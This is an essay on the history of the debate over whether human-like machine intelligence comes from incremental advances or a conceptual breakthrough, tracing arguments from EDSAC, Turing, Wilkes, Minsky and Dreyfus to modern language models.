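# Will machines that think like humans come from small advances or from a single breakthrough?

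## What the claim means and the machines it was first made about

Since the first electronic computers began running in the late 1940s, the people who build and study them have disagreed about how machines would come to match human thought. Some have expected incremental advances, meaning small gains in understanding, method, machinery or performance that each build on what already works. Others have expected such gains to fall short until somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough, a new principle that makes possible a task no refinement of earlier methods could do. The argument began over machines with too little memory to hold one printed page, and it continues in 2026 over systems that converse fluently.

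"It will come gradually" can mean at least four things, and "think like humans" at least two. These meanings are easier to distinguish with a particular machine in mind. EDSAC is a good example because Maurice Wilkes, who led its construction at Cambridge, was also among the first to write for the general public about whether such machines could ever think.

### A computer of 1950

EDSAC ran its first program on 6 May 1949. It weighed two tons and filled a room. The University of Cambridge's technical notes on the machine list some 3,000 valves (the glass vacuum tubes that did the switching before transistors) in 12 racks, drawing about 12 kilowatts. An average instruction took 1.5 thousandths of a second, so the machine ran roughly 650 a second. A multiplication took three times as long.

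EDSAC's memory, called the store, consisted of tubes of mercury about five feet long. A number entered one end of a tube as a train of ultrasonic pulses, travelled to the other end and was sent back to the start. Freddie Williams, an engineer on the rival Manchester computer, explained the method on BBC radio by comparing it to a man who shouts numbers at a distant cliff and repeats each echo as it returns, so that he can keep more numbers in the air than he could remember. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reprints the passage. Until 1952, when a second set of tubes doubled its capacity, the store held 512 words of 17 binary digits each, about one kilobyte.

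Unlike most earlier calculators, EDSAC had a stored program. Operators of the older machines had to move switches and parts into place for each new calculation, as the Whipple Museum's *The EDSAC and Computing in Cambridge* explains. EDSAC's users punched their instructions on paper tape, and the machine read them into the same store that held the numbers. An instruction was therefore a kind of number, and a program could do arithmetic on its own instructions.

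The other essential feature was the conditional jump, an instruction that sends the machine to a different place in the program only if some result passes a test. Wilkes (1951), in *Can Machines Think?*, gives an example that uses both features. British money then had 12 pence to the shilling and 240 pence to the pound. To convert 1,000 pence, the machine subtracts 240 repeatedly and jumps out of the loop when another subtraction would go below zero. Four subtractions give four pounds, with 40 pence left. The program then changes its own 240 to 12 and runs the same instructions again. Three subtractions give three shillings, with 4 pence left, so the answer is four pounds, three shillings and fourpence.

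A handful of instructions can in this way do a very long job. The mathematician Max Newman, in another of the broadcasts that Jones collected, thought this was the real source of the machines' power. If 100,000 operations needed a tape of 100,000 instructions, he argued, whoever punched the tape might as well do the sums themselves. Jones fairly objects that the tape could be used again on other data. Newman also said that a machine "obeys" an instruction as a train obeys the points, going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if they are set the other. He warned against picturing the machine as reading the instruction and making a choice.

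EDSAC had only 18 kinds of instruction. Alan Turing's work of 1936, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* sets out, explains why so few can be enough. Turing argued that any definite method of calculation breaks down into very simple steps: read a symbol, write one, move along, act according to what is there. Each method has its own table of steps, which we would now call a program. He then proved that a single machine can read the table of any other machine and do whatever that machine would have done. Such a universal machine can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough storage and time.

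The proviso about storage and time matters a great deal in practice, and EDSAC had little of either to spare. But the result changed the question, as Wilkes observed, from whether somebody could design a special machine for a task to whether somebody could write the program.

### Four claims under one name

Some people who say that machine intelligence comes gradually mean that it needs many ideas, none of them decisive. That can be true even if performance rises abruptly, as it did with EDSAC. The University of Cambridge's *Celebrating EDSAC* (2026) describes how Wilkes took the overall design from John von Neumann's report on an American machine, the mercury tubes from wartime radar, and the tape and printers from telecommunications. Performance didn't rise with each idea. It jumped once the machine worked, raising productivity 1,500 times over people with mechanical desk calculators, by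 an estimate The National Museum of Computing repeats.

Others mean that performance rises smoothly, which can happen even when a machine's working principle changes. EDSAC's tape reader took in under 7 characters a second in the spring of 1949, 16 from that October and 50 from early 1950. Those gains look steady, although the last reader was photoelectric and the earlier ones were electromechanical.

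A third group means that the gains come from larger machines, not new ideas. Suppose a Cambridge scientist had written a program in 1951 that needed 700 words of store. It would not have run at all. In 1952, with the second set of mercury tubes in place, it would have run in full without any new idea. This example fits the larger-machines claim but contradicts the smooth-performance claim. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, growing computing power drove progress for most of the past half-decade, with gains so regular that people called them scaling laws. Then headlines that scaling was dead began to appear, and the release of GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, seemed to confirm them.

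The remaining claim is that later machines work on the same basic principles as early ones. Wilkes expected this when he remarked that future computers would differ from his in size and not in complexity. He was largely right about the hardware. According to the Cambridge booklet, nearly all computers since EDSAC have kept program and data in one memory, and anyone who has programmed a modern machine at the lowest level would understand EDSAC's instructions immediately. But the methods that run on the hardware have changed. *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM on the origins of the field, calls the present reliance on neural networks a "profound break" with earlier approaches to artificial intelligence. Both statements can be correct, in which case the same-principles claim holds for the computer, but the larger-machines claim fails because new methods also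 contributed.

Much of the argument since 1950 has used evidence for one of these claims as proof of another. A smooth rise in test scores doesn't show how many ideas produced it. Pointing to one decisive invention, such as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind most current language systems, is an argument against the larger-machines claim, but it doesn't show that performance jumped.

### Reproducing human thought and matching it

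"Thinking like a human" might mean using the same process as a human mind or getting equally good results by any process. What would count as success depends on which meaning is used.

Definitions of a thinking machine at the time were loose enough to support either answer to the question. Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains* (1949), which the Communications of the ACM column discusses, counted a machine as thinking if it handled information, moved it around internally and could flexibly control the order of its operations. By that definition thinking machines already existed, and readers could build one from two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of homemade tape readers. Turing's 1950 proposal was far more demanding, because it required a machine answering typed questions to pass for a person. The examiner judges only whether the answers match a person's and learns nothing about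 how the machine reached them.

Early researchers often hoped that programs that solved problems would also shed light on the mind. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon believed this of programs like their Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in the mid-1950s by searching through possible steps. But according to Communications of the ACM, later theorem provers far outdid the Logic Theorist with techniques that were not meant to mirror human reasoning, and chess programs on a phone now beat grandmasters using methods that human minds don't plausibly use.

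So a person could consistently hold that reproducing human thought needs a breakthrough in brain science, while matching it needs only better engineering. Wilkes allowed for something like this when he wrote that the method finally used to teach a machine might have little in common with how people are taught. Nearly all the available evidence concerns matching, because we can score results but nobody has an account of human thinking complete enough to check a program against.

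### Neural networks, training and language models

In June 1950 the physicist Donald MacKay told BBC listeners that the new digital computers were inadequate as models of the mind. According to *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016), he imagined a machine built from gates that open only when a signal exceeds a randomly varying threshold, so that its reactions would be probabilistic rather than fixed. MacKay apparently thought this required an entirely new type of machine, but engineers today do something related in software on ordinary computers.

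A neural network is a large collection of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the products and passes on a result. One common rule is to pass on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. There is nothing in this that EDSAC could not do. Working from the instruction list in the Cambridge booklet, one can put together the core of a unit with two inputs in seven orders:

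| EDSAC order | Effect |
|---|---|
| T | Store the old total elsewhere and clear the accumulator, the register where sums build up |
| H | Copy the first input into the multiplier register |
| V | Multiply it by the first weight and add the product to the accumulator |
| H | Copy the second input into the multiplier register |
| V | Multiply it by the second weight and add the product |
| A | Add a fixed number that shifts the point at which the unit responds |
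| G | Jump to another part of the program if the total is negative |

At EDSAC's speeds this takes about a sixtieth of a second. But a useful network needs many units, and its weights are hard to find.

Training finds the weights. For example, a unit with one weight, set at 0.5, receives an input of 2 and should output 3. It outputs 1, so the training program raises the weight a little, to 0.6, and the output becomes 1.2. After enough corrections the weight settles at 1.5. In a large network, the program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly at once, and moves on to the next example. Programmers write the correction procedure but do not choose the weights, and in a large network they usually cannot say what any particular weight is for.

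A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that could come next. It is trained on ordinary writing, where the correct answer is the fragment that actually comes next. To produce text, the program picks a probable fragment, adds it to the end and repeats. After this training, developers train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Reasoning models get extra training in working through a problem at length before answering.

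Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication of numbers whose decimal point can move. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. Training compute and benchmark scores rise together closely enough that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls training compute a useful proxy for what a model can do. When the institute estimated models' compute from their scores alone, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

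Benchmark scores are still only an indirect measure of whether a model can match human work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index.

### How long EDSAC would need

Comparing EDSAC with GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, gives a rough measure of how much computing power has grown since 1950. In a mid-2025 survey, Epoch AI estimated from the hardware and the length of the training run that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it marks as low-precision. If EDSAC did one of these operations with each instruction, at 650 instructions a second, it would need about 3 × 10²² seconds to do them all, which is roughly 10¹⁵ years, or some 70,000 times the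 age of the universe.

The original GPT-4 training run took 90 to 100 days (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*), so OpenAI's hardware worked about four million billion times as fast as EDSAC. By December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month.

An error of two or three times in the estimate hardly matters at this scale, but the estimate also overstates what EDSAC could do. The machine had no floating-point arithmetic, so each operation would have needed a string of instructions. Its store could not have held the weights, so EDSAC as built would never have finished. Reading in the training text would also have been hopelessly slow, since one novel of half a million characters takes nearly three hours at 50 characters a second. In its early days the machine tended to break down every few minutes. Epoch AI's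 count of training compute also covers only the final run and leaves out earlier experiments.

A larger omission is that the figure of 10¹⁵ years covers only the time to run a method that nobody had in 1950. Wilkes would have needed both the complete training program for GPT-4 and OpenAI's hardware, since no machine on earth could then have made use of the program, and he would not have known what to run on the hardware. The figure of 2 × 10²⁵ operations also depends on the method. A worse method would have needed more operations to reach the same level of ability and a better one fewer, so the figure already reflects seventy years of ideas.

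## The pioneers' case for gradual arrival

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years to get from the computers of his day to one that could pass for a person in typed conversation. This is probably the most concrete statement of the gradual view from that period, but Turing did not recommend the approach. He gave the figure to show why somebody should look for a quicker way.

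Other early writers also expected progress to be gradual, but their reasons don't all support the same claim. Some are good reasons to think later machines would work on the same principles as early ones. Others suggest that intelligence takes many ideas, none of them decisive. Very little of what the pioneers wrote shows that performance would rise smoothly, or that larger machines alone would be enough.

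### A problem of programming

In a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing started from the universal machine. He reasoned that if a brain is a machine whose behaviour is calculable in principle, a digital computer with the right program and enough storage and speed would behave like a brain. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to do the calculation, and that the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules out such predictions even in theory.

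Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a suitable program exists. People might find it by small steps, in one leap or never. But the argument does make one breakthrough unnecessary, the invention of a new kind of machine, such as the probabilistic one that Donald MacKay imagined. Turing answered objections of this type with the example of the differential analyser, a calculator that worked with continuously varying quantities. If an examiner asks the analyser for the value of pi, its answer may be slightly off, and a digital computer can't predict by how much. But the digital computer can pick at random between 3.12 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely, and the examiner will have great trouble telling the two machines apart. This is a strong argument for the same-principles claim, at least for hardware.

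Turing estimated how much storage the machine would need, measured in binary digits. He put the Manchester computer's capacity at about 165,000 digits, while estimates for the brain ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵. He favoured the low end and thought visual memories took up most of the brain's storage. He said he would be surprised if the conversation game needed more than 10⁹ digits, half his figure for the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He considered 10⁷ digits practicable with the techniques of 1950 and expected engineers to reach the larger capacity.

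Turing did not think the machines needed to be any faster. Their parts worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells, and he counted this as a safety margin, which was a large mistake. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a survey of the field for Fortune magazine, put the brain at roughly ten billion nerve cells. These can all be active at the same time, whereas a computer of the period, as Wilkes pointed out, performed one basic operation at a time. Even with a thousandfold advantage in speed, such a machine would be ten million times too slow to match ten billion cells. Turing believed that only a small fraction of the brain's capacity serves the higher kinds of thinking, which would reduce the deficit, but the fraction would have to be implausibly small to remove it. The method that eventually produced fluent conversation needed even more computation, and EDSAC would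 have taken some 10¹⁵ years to train GPT-4.

Turing considered the hardware question settled, so he turned to the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, one person could fill EDSAC's entire 1950 store in under nine days, but the same person would need a million days to write 10⁹ digits. Sixty people would need about 46 years without a day off, or 56 years if they worked 300 days a year. Turing therefore gave a round figure of fifty years, which he said would be enough "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

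The calculation works only if the programmers waste no time and know what to write. Wasted time was already a nuisance. Wilkes said in his own BBC talk, which Jones quotes, that finding trivial slips took up a good deal of the time needed to put a new problem on the machine. Not knowing what to write is a much worse problem, because extra staff don't help. Turing acknowledged this in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he compared the task to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The castaway lacks paper, and wouldn't know what to write even if he had it. Turing called the lack of paper a technical or financial problem and the lack of knowledge a more fundamental one.

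So "mainly a problem of programming" covers two very different jobs, writing out a method that people already understand and discovering a new one. The sixty programmers could do the first through slow, steady work, but discovery doesn't progress at a fixed daily rate.

### The child machine

Turing's quicker way was to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the mind at birth was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. If so, a programmer could write the child program without much trouble, and educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

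Turing did not expect anyone to get the child program right the first time. He proposed to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and keep the better one. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's design as the hereditary material, changes to the design as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it.

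This is an argument for gradual research, but it tacitly assumes that small changes in the design make visible differences in how well the machine learns. If nearly all designs learn nothing and a rare few learn a great deal, the experimenter has no small improvements to build on and must find a good design by luck or insight. Turing gave no reason to think the assumption holds. He had taught one such machine "a few things", but by a method he thought too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

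Turing was more careful about the teaching. A machine can learn from rewards and punishments if each reward makes the behaviour before it more likely and each punishment makes it less likely. But a teacher who can communicate only this way can pass on no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and was hit for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well. The teacher would use rewards to teach the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and then give most of the instruction as orders.

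He also expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the pupil, which is largely true of people who train neural networks today.

The child machine doesn't fit the many-ideas claim as well as the sixty programmers do. If it works, most of its ability comes from education, and the crucial invention is one fairly small program that can learn anything. Whoever found that program could fairly claim a conceptual breakthrough. Turing seems to have expected this sort of ending. In the 1951 talk he said there were plenty of ideas but no way yet to know which were important, as at the start of a detective story, when any trifle may matter. Once the investigator has solved the case, he said, the jury needs to hear only the essential facts.

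### The super-critical mind

Turing also described how a sudden change might happen without any new idea. He was answering the objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do, which goes back to Ada Lovelace's notes on Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer. He conceded that an idea put into such a machine might produce a brief response and die away, like a neutron entering an atomic pile that is too small. In a large enough pile, each neutron releases more than one other, and the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds are "sub-critical" and return less than one idea for each they receive, while a few are super-critical, so that one idea can set off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical too.

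Turing gave no formula, but a simple one fits. Suppose each idea leads on average to *k* further ideas. One idea from outside then yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … ideas in total, which comes to 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9, and 100 when *k* is 0.99. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Engineers could therefore raise *k* by the same small amount every year and see very little change for decades, until one more improvement of the same size had an enormous effect.

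Size makes the difference in the pile, so the analogy fits the claim about larger machines but contradicts the claim that performance rises smoothly. I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, made a similar forecast in 1962. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes it at length. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. A machine educated to Newton's level could design its own successor, and scientific progress would become explosive.

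Neither man had evidence of where the threshold lay. Turing admitted that his analogies were not convincing arguments and called them "recitations tending to produce belief".

### Wilkes and the general learning program

Wilkes agreed with Turing about the hardware but was more doubtful about the program. His 1951 article begins with a kind of learning that any experienced programmer of the time could have produced. The machine receives a message in Morse code and compares each character with a stored list until it finds the matching letter. It also counts how often each letter occurs and moves the common ones to the top of the list, so after a few sentences it decodes faster. If the next message is in another language, the machine slows down at first, then speeds up as the new counts accumulate. Wilkes thought a demonstration might be quite impressive until somebody explained how it worked.

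The program works because the programmer has foreseen everything. If alternate sentences came in different languages, the counts would be useless unless the programmer had thought of that too. Wilkes then considered harder cases. He said that a program that learned noughts and crosses by trial and error was possible, although nobody had written one, and that with "a greater stretch of the imagination" one could conceive of a program that learned draughts. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a draughts-learning program working by the end of the decade.

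Wilkes then considered a program that could learn any subject. The operator would enter a question, the machine would print an answer, and the operator would indicate in his next message whether he approved. The machine would keep changing its own program to win as much approval as possible. Wilkes judged this "altogether of a different order of difficulty" and knew of no detailed suggestion for how to do it. He had read Turing's paper of the year before, so he evidently did not regard the child machine as one.

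Wilkes said that the operator would need patience, and Turing's point about rewards shows one reason why he was right to be cautious. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one binary digit of information, so an operator who gave one every ten seconds, day and night, would need over 300 years to supply 10⁹ digits.

His remark about size and complexity concerned only the hardware, though it sounds like a claim that more of the same will do. He had already explained that whatever complexity there is lies in the program. So the remark supports the same-principles claim, and the rest of the article counts against the larger-machines claim. He thought great progress would have to wait for much bigger machines, but he also described a gap in method that no amount of storage would fill.

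One could reply that programmers might achieve generality gradually, by foreseeing more situations each year until they had covered all the important ones. Wilkes allowed that the principles behind his simple learners might extend to more complicated situations, but he did not suggest that they would extend to every important one.

### Armer's continuum and the analogy with flight

Paul Armer, of the RAND Corporation, argued for gradual progress more directly in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1963). He described thought as an n-dimensional continuum, a space with many scales that each measure a different ability, and objected to treating it as something a machine either has or lacks. A desk calculator would be far along the scale for arithmetic and at zero on the scale for conversation. People are far along most of the scales. On this view, research moves machines further along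 them, and Armer pointed out that researchers had "slowly chipped away" at the list of tasks only humans could do.

The continuum is a sensible way to describe performance, and it removes the need for a yes-or-no answer. But a scale that extends to human performance doesn't show that machines can reach that level. Armer also had to assume that the methods that had brought machines part of the way would keep improving them, or that new methods would be found in time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this assumption.

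The shrinking list is better evidence because it records what researchers actually did. But researchers presumably take the easier tasks first, and nobody knows how long the list is. Turing had used a similar image more cautiously. He wrote that when we explain a function of the mind mechanically, we feel that we have removed a skin from an onion and that the real mind is still underneath. He left open whether we would eventually reach the real mind or find nothing in the last skin, and Armer's list does not show which is true.

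Armer also compared thinking machines with flying machines. The comparison is useful against anyone who insists that a machine must work like a brain, since an aeroplane doesn't flap its wings. But it supports the case for a conceptual breakthrough better than the case for gradual arrival. People had watched birds for thousands of years, and Armer himself credits human flight to an understanding of aerodynamic lift, the principle they had lacked.

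He could answer that many people worked over a long time to understand lift. Flight would then fit the many-ideas claim, but it would not show that performance improves smoothly, because a machine with half the lift it needs stays on the ground.

John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT were less sure how far researchers had to go. Burck quotes a paper in which they compare researchers to pioneers at the edge of a new continent who have tested their axes on twigs and made paper boats. The pioneers can in principle fell any tree and cross any river, but in practice a tree may be miles thick and the continent may be two light-years across. They see no river of molten lava, which would prove at once that their tools were useless.

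This argument is honest but weak. It rests only on the tools working on small cases and on no obstacle of a different kind being in view, and researchers can't see far ahead so early in the work. The image of a continent also understates the difference between what is possible in principle and in practice. In principle a computer could play perfect draughts by checking every line of play, but Burck gives the number of choices in a game as 10⁴⁰, more than the fastest computer could work through in the age of the universe. Faster checking would not have solved this, so Samuel used rules of thumb that let the program ignore most of the choices.

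### Whether understanding has to come first

Samuel expected gradual progress because he thought the computer's limitations lie in the people who program it. He told Burck that a machine cannot do anything until somebody has shown it how to proceed, and that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes more intelligence, or at least more understanding, than being intelligent oneself. Human understanding grows slowly, so on this argument machines will improve at the pace at which people come to understand thinking, and people will stay in charge of them.

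This rests on Lovelace's principle that a machine can do whatever we know how to order it to do. The BBC speakers of 1951 had already disagreed about it. Jones recounts that the physicist Douglas Hartree accepted it, Max Newman had some reservations, and Turing rejected the usual inference from it. Turing agreed that a machine does only what we order, but said we needn't understand what the order will lead to. A gardener, for example, can grow a plant from seed without knowing how germination works.

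Almost everything in Samuel's argument depends on this. If he was right, nobody could get a machine to converse before somebody had explained conversation, so a sudden advance in machines would require a sudden advance in psychology. But engineers might get abilities they could not explain, and these might arrive all at once, if Turing was right.

Samuel had some evidence from his own program, which learned from experience and beat him consistently. He attributed its success to memory, accuracy and speed, which allowed a detailed and unimaginative analysis that would have taken a person years. He knew how it won because he had designed its method. He also guessed that the chance of somebody copying the brain without understanding thought was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

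Language models have turned out closer to Turing's seed. Their developers understand the training procedure very well but the resulting abilities rather poorly. That is a serious problem for Samuel's premise, but it doesn't refute a weaker version, that people must understand how to make a machine learn before it can learn much. People may well have developed that understanding, which isn't an understanding of thought, in many small steps.

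### Minsky's denial of a single principle

Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, gave the fullest defence of the idea that intelligence has no secret. *The Society of Mind* (1986) builds a mind out of simple "agents", each about as complicated as a short piece of code. In a late section, *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he wrote that the power of intelligence comes from diversity and "not from any single, perfect principle". The Academy of Achievement's biography of Minsky explains that he held this view because different tasks require fundamentally different mechanisms. His book therefore offers no basic principle from which the rest follows, and *Examining the Society of Mind* points out that it contains no universal method of inference or unifying mathematical theory.

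Minsky had organised research this way since the early 1960s. In *Developing ideas of intelligence in the 1960s*, he recalled writing a long paper in which each chapter suggested areas for study, after which his students spent ten years writing programs that each handled one aspect of ordinary thinking. Burck lists the areas as search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction.

If different tasks do need fundamentally different mechanisms, no single discovery can be enough. But five mechanisms could still require five breakthroughs, so a person could accept all of Minsky's book and expect progress to come in sudden jumps. The book supports the claim that many ideas are needed, but it gives no reason to think that larger machines would be enough.

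The premise also looks weaker than it did in 1986. One training method, predicting text, now produces programs that translate, write code and answer questions about the law. Minsky's defenders could say that a trained network contains many different mechanisms, which is hard to rule out while nobody knows what most of the weights do. That might support his account of the mind, but it would not justify the research programme, because nobody had to design the mechanisms one at a time.

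Minsky and Turing disagreed about how much designers would have to build into a learning machine. Minsky argued in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* that a machine would need the kind of commonsense knowledge a small child has before it could truly learn by itself. Turing compared the child's mind to a nearly blank notebook. The more knowledge people must write in by hand, the closer the job comes to Turing's estimate of sixty programmers working for fifty years.

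### How the forecasts turned out

Several of these people gave dates. The table sets some of their forecasts, as Turing, Burck and Muehlhauser give them, beside what happened.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: after five minutes of questioning, an average examiner has at most a 70 per cent chance of telling machine from person | About 2000 | Storage of 10⁹ digits was commonplace by then, but nobody had the program |
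| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Good, 1962: machines take on the hardest problems of science | 1978 | No such machine existed in 1978 |
| Minsky, 1964: a reasonable conversation with a computer | 1974, or 1969 with hard work | Programs managed this on open topics in the early 2020s |
| Samuel, 1964: business people discuss tasks with computers almost as they do with employees | About 1984 | Something like this began in the 2020s |

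All of their forecasts were too early. Turing allowed the most time, and his error was proportionally the smallest, if we count the fluent programs of about 2023 as close enough to what he had in mind. When Burck asked about chess in 1964, no program played much better than an advanced novice. Simon's forecast still had three years to run, and he stood by it.

Two of the best-known failed predictions are less clear-cut than people claim. A 1970 Life magazine article quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage, as Muehlhauser shows, he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face.

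Gradual progress can take longer than predicted, so a missed date is not in itself an argument against it. It matters which part was late. In Turing's case, the computer storage he predicted arrived on time but the program didn't, as one would expect if ideas were the bottleneck. But the program that finally worked needed far more computing power than anyone had in 2000, so we can't tell from the delay whether ideas or hardware held it back.

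Not all the optimists were gradualists, either. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says that many of the first researchers believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that they could isolate these in chess as easily as anywhere else. This belief is close to the opposite of Minsky's later view. People who hold this belief can expect rapid success because they think there are only a few things to find.

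By the early 1970s the mood had changed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later than that. John McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal, by one account, of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 he told a reporter that the field needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He wanted 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first, and he thought it would take between five and 500 years.

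## The argument that small gains do not add up

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on early machine translation, thought his colleagues had misread their success. He wrote in 1960 that they had quickly solved many problems, but that these were the simplest ones and the "few" that remained were very hard. He used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistaken assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal.

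In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this suspicion into a general argument against the AI research of his day. The editors of a well-known anthology had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a later version, in which the climber is a monkey and Dreyfus credits the comparison to his brother Stuart, an engineer.

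The monkey does get closer to the moon with each branch, and a 20-metre tree covers about one part in 19 million of the distance. But climbing stops working at the top of the tree, and skill at it doesn't help with the rest of the journey. So anyone who accuses a researcher of the first-step fallacy has to show that the researcher's method will stop working before it reaches the goal. Pointing out that the gains are small isn't enough, because the early gains on any long journey are small.

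Dreyfus saw that progress could slow even on the right path. As an object accelerates towards the speed of light, each further gain in speed is harder, but the object still gets closer. He asked whether AI was in that position or in the tree climber's. Progress would slow in both cases, so he needed separate evidence of a ceiling.

### Early success, then stagnation

Dreyfus surveyed four fields in a paper for the RAND Corporation. In three of them, he found the same pattern of quick success on easy cases followed by unexpected difficulties.

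Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary for translation in 1954. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research, and by the end Oettinger himself thought the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation was grim. Machines that read print also fell short of early hopes. In 1957 a researcher promised that within two years a machine would read a whole page at a glance. Two years later the best estimate was five years. In 1963 Oettinger expected such machines to handle only very uniform material, such as typewriting.

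The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that Pappus had given the same proof in about 300 AD. The program's author predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. A chess program at Los Alamos played poor but legal games on a six-by-six board in 1956. Dreyfus complained that the only improvement nine years later was that machines could play on the full board, still poorly.

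The fourth field, pattern recognition, had no early success. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser reported that programs could identify a letter only by features a programmer had chosen for them, and that nobody knew how to get a program to find its own. Dreyfus mentioned one partial exception, a program that made up its own tests and kept the useful ones, but it recognised only five letters.

All this shows that the forecasts were bad. It is much weaker evidence of a limit to what small gains can achieve, because ten years is a short time and the machines had very little computing power.

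Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, denied that there was any stagnation. Papert worked at MIT, and his memo is furious throughout, but it contains a serious argument about how a field matures. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes. By the 1960s the people working on supersonic airliners were solving specialised problems, and most of them could not have built an aeroplane themselves. An onlooker who counted only finished aeroplanes would conclude that the field had stalled. Papert thought Dreyfus made the same mistake about artificial intelligence, and added that Dreyfus relied on old papers from anthologies.

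The analogy explains how real progress could be hard to see, but it makes the gradual view hard to test. If specialised results count as progress whether or not any machine becomes more capable, no record could count against the view. Papert also claimed that performance had improved steadily, which people could check. His best example was a chess program that had beaten his opponent, Dreyfus.

Dreyfus expanded the argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In November 1973, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the history stale and asked why anyone should still care that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program in 1960. The reviewer wrote that AI researchers had since learned that people were cleverer than they had supposed, and had moved from trying to solve the problem directly to accumulating "know-how", an approach that suited the nature of intelligence.

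That is a version of the claim that intelligence needs many ideas, none of them decisive. It may be right, but it doesn't answer the argument that small gains do not add up, because tree climbers accumulate know-how too. To answer that argument, the review would have to show that know-how from one kind of program helps in building the next, and it gives no evidence on this.

### What the programs left out

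Dreyfus's evidence for a ceiling came from comparing how programs and people do the same task. He thought people use several forms of information processing that the programs lacked.

Dreyfus called one of these fringe consciousness. Newell and Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud. He began by saying that he noticed an undefended rook, then worked through possible moves one at a time, much as a program would. Newell and Simon estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions in choosing a move, so this player could hardly have found the rook by examining everything. Dreyfus asked why, if the player had been checking thousands of positions unconsciously, he would then switch to doing it slowly and consciously. Dreyfus concluded that cues from all over the board affect where a player looks without the player considering any of them separately, in the way that people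 notice a ticking clock only when it stops.

Dreyfus also pointed to the ability to tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned logic proofs by first ignoring minor details. It had twelve rules for changing one formula into another, which the programmers had sorted into eight essential and four inessential rules before writing it. Dreyfus thought the sorting, which people had done, was the part that took insight.

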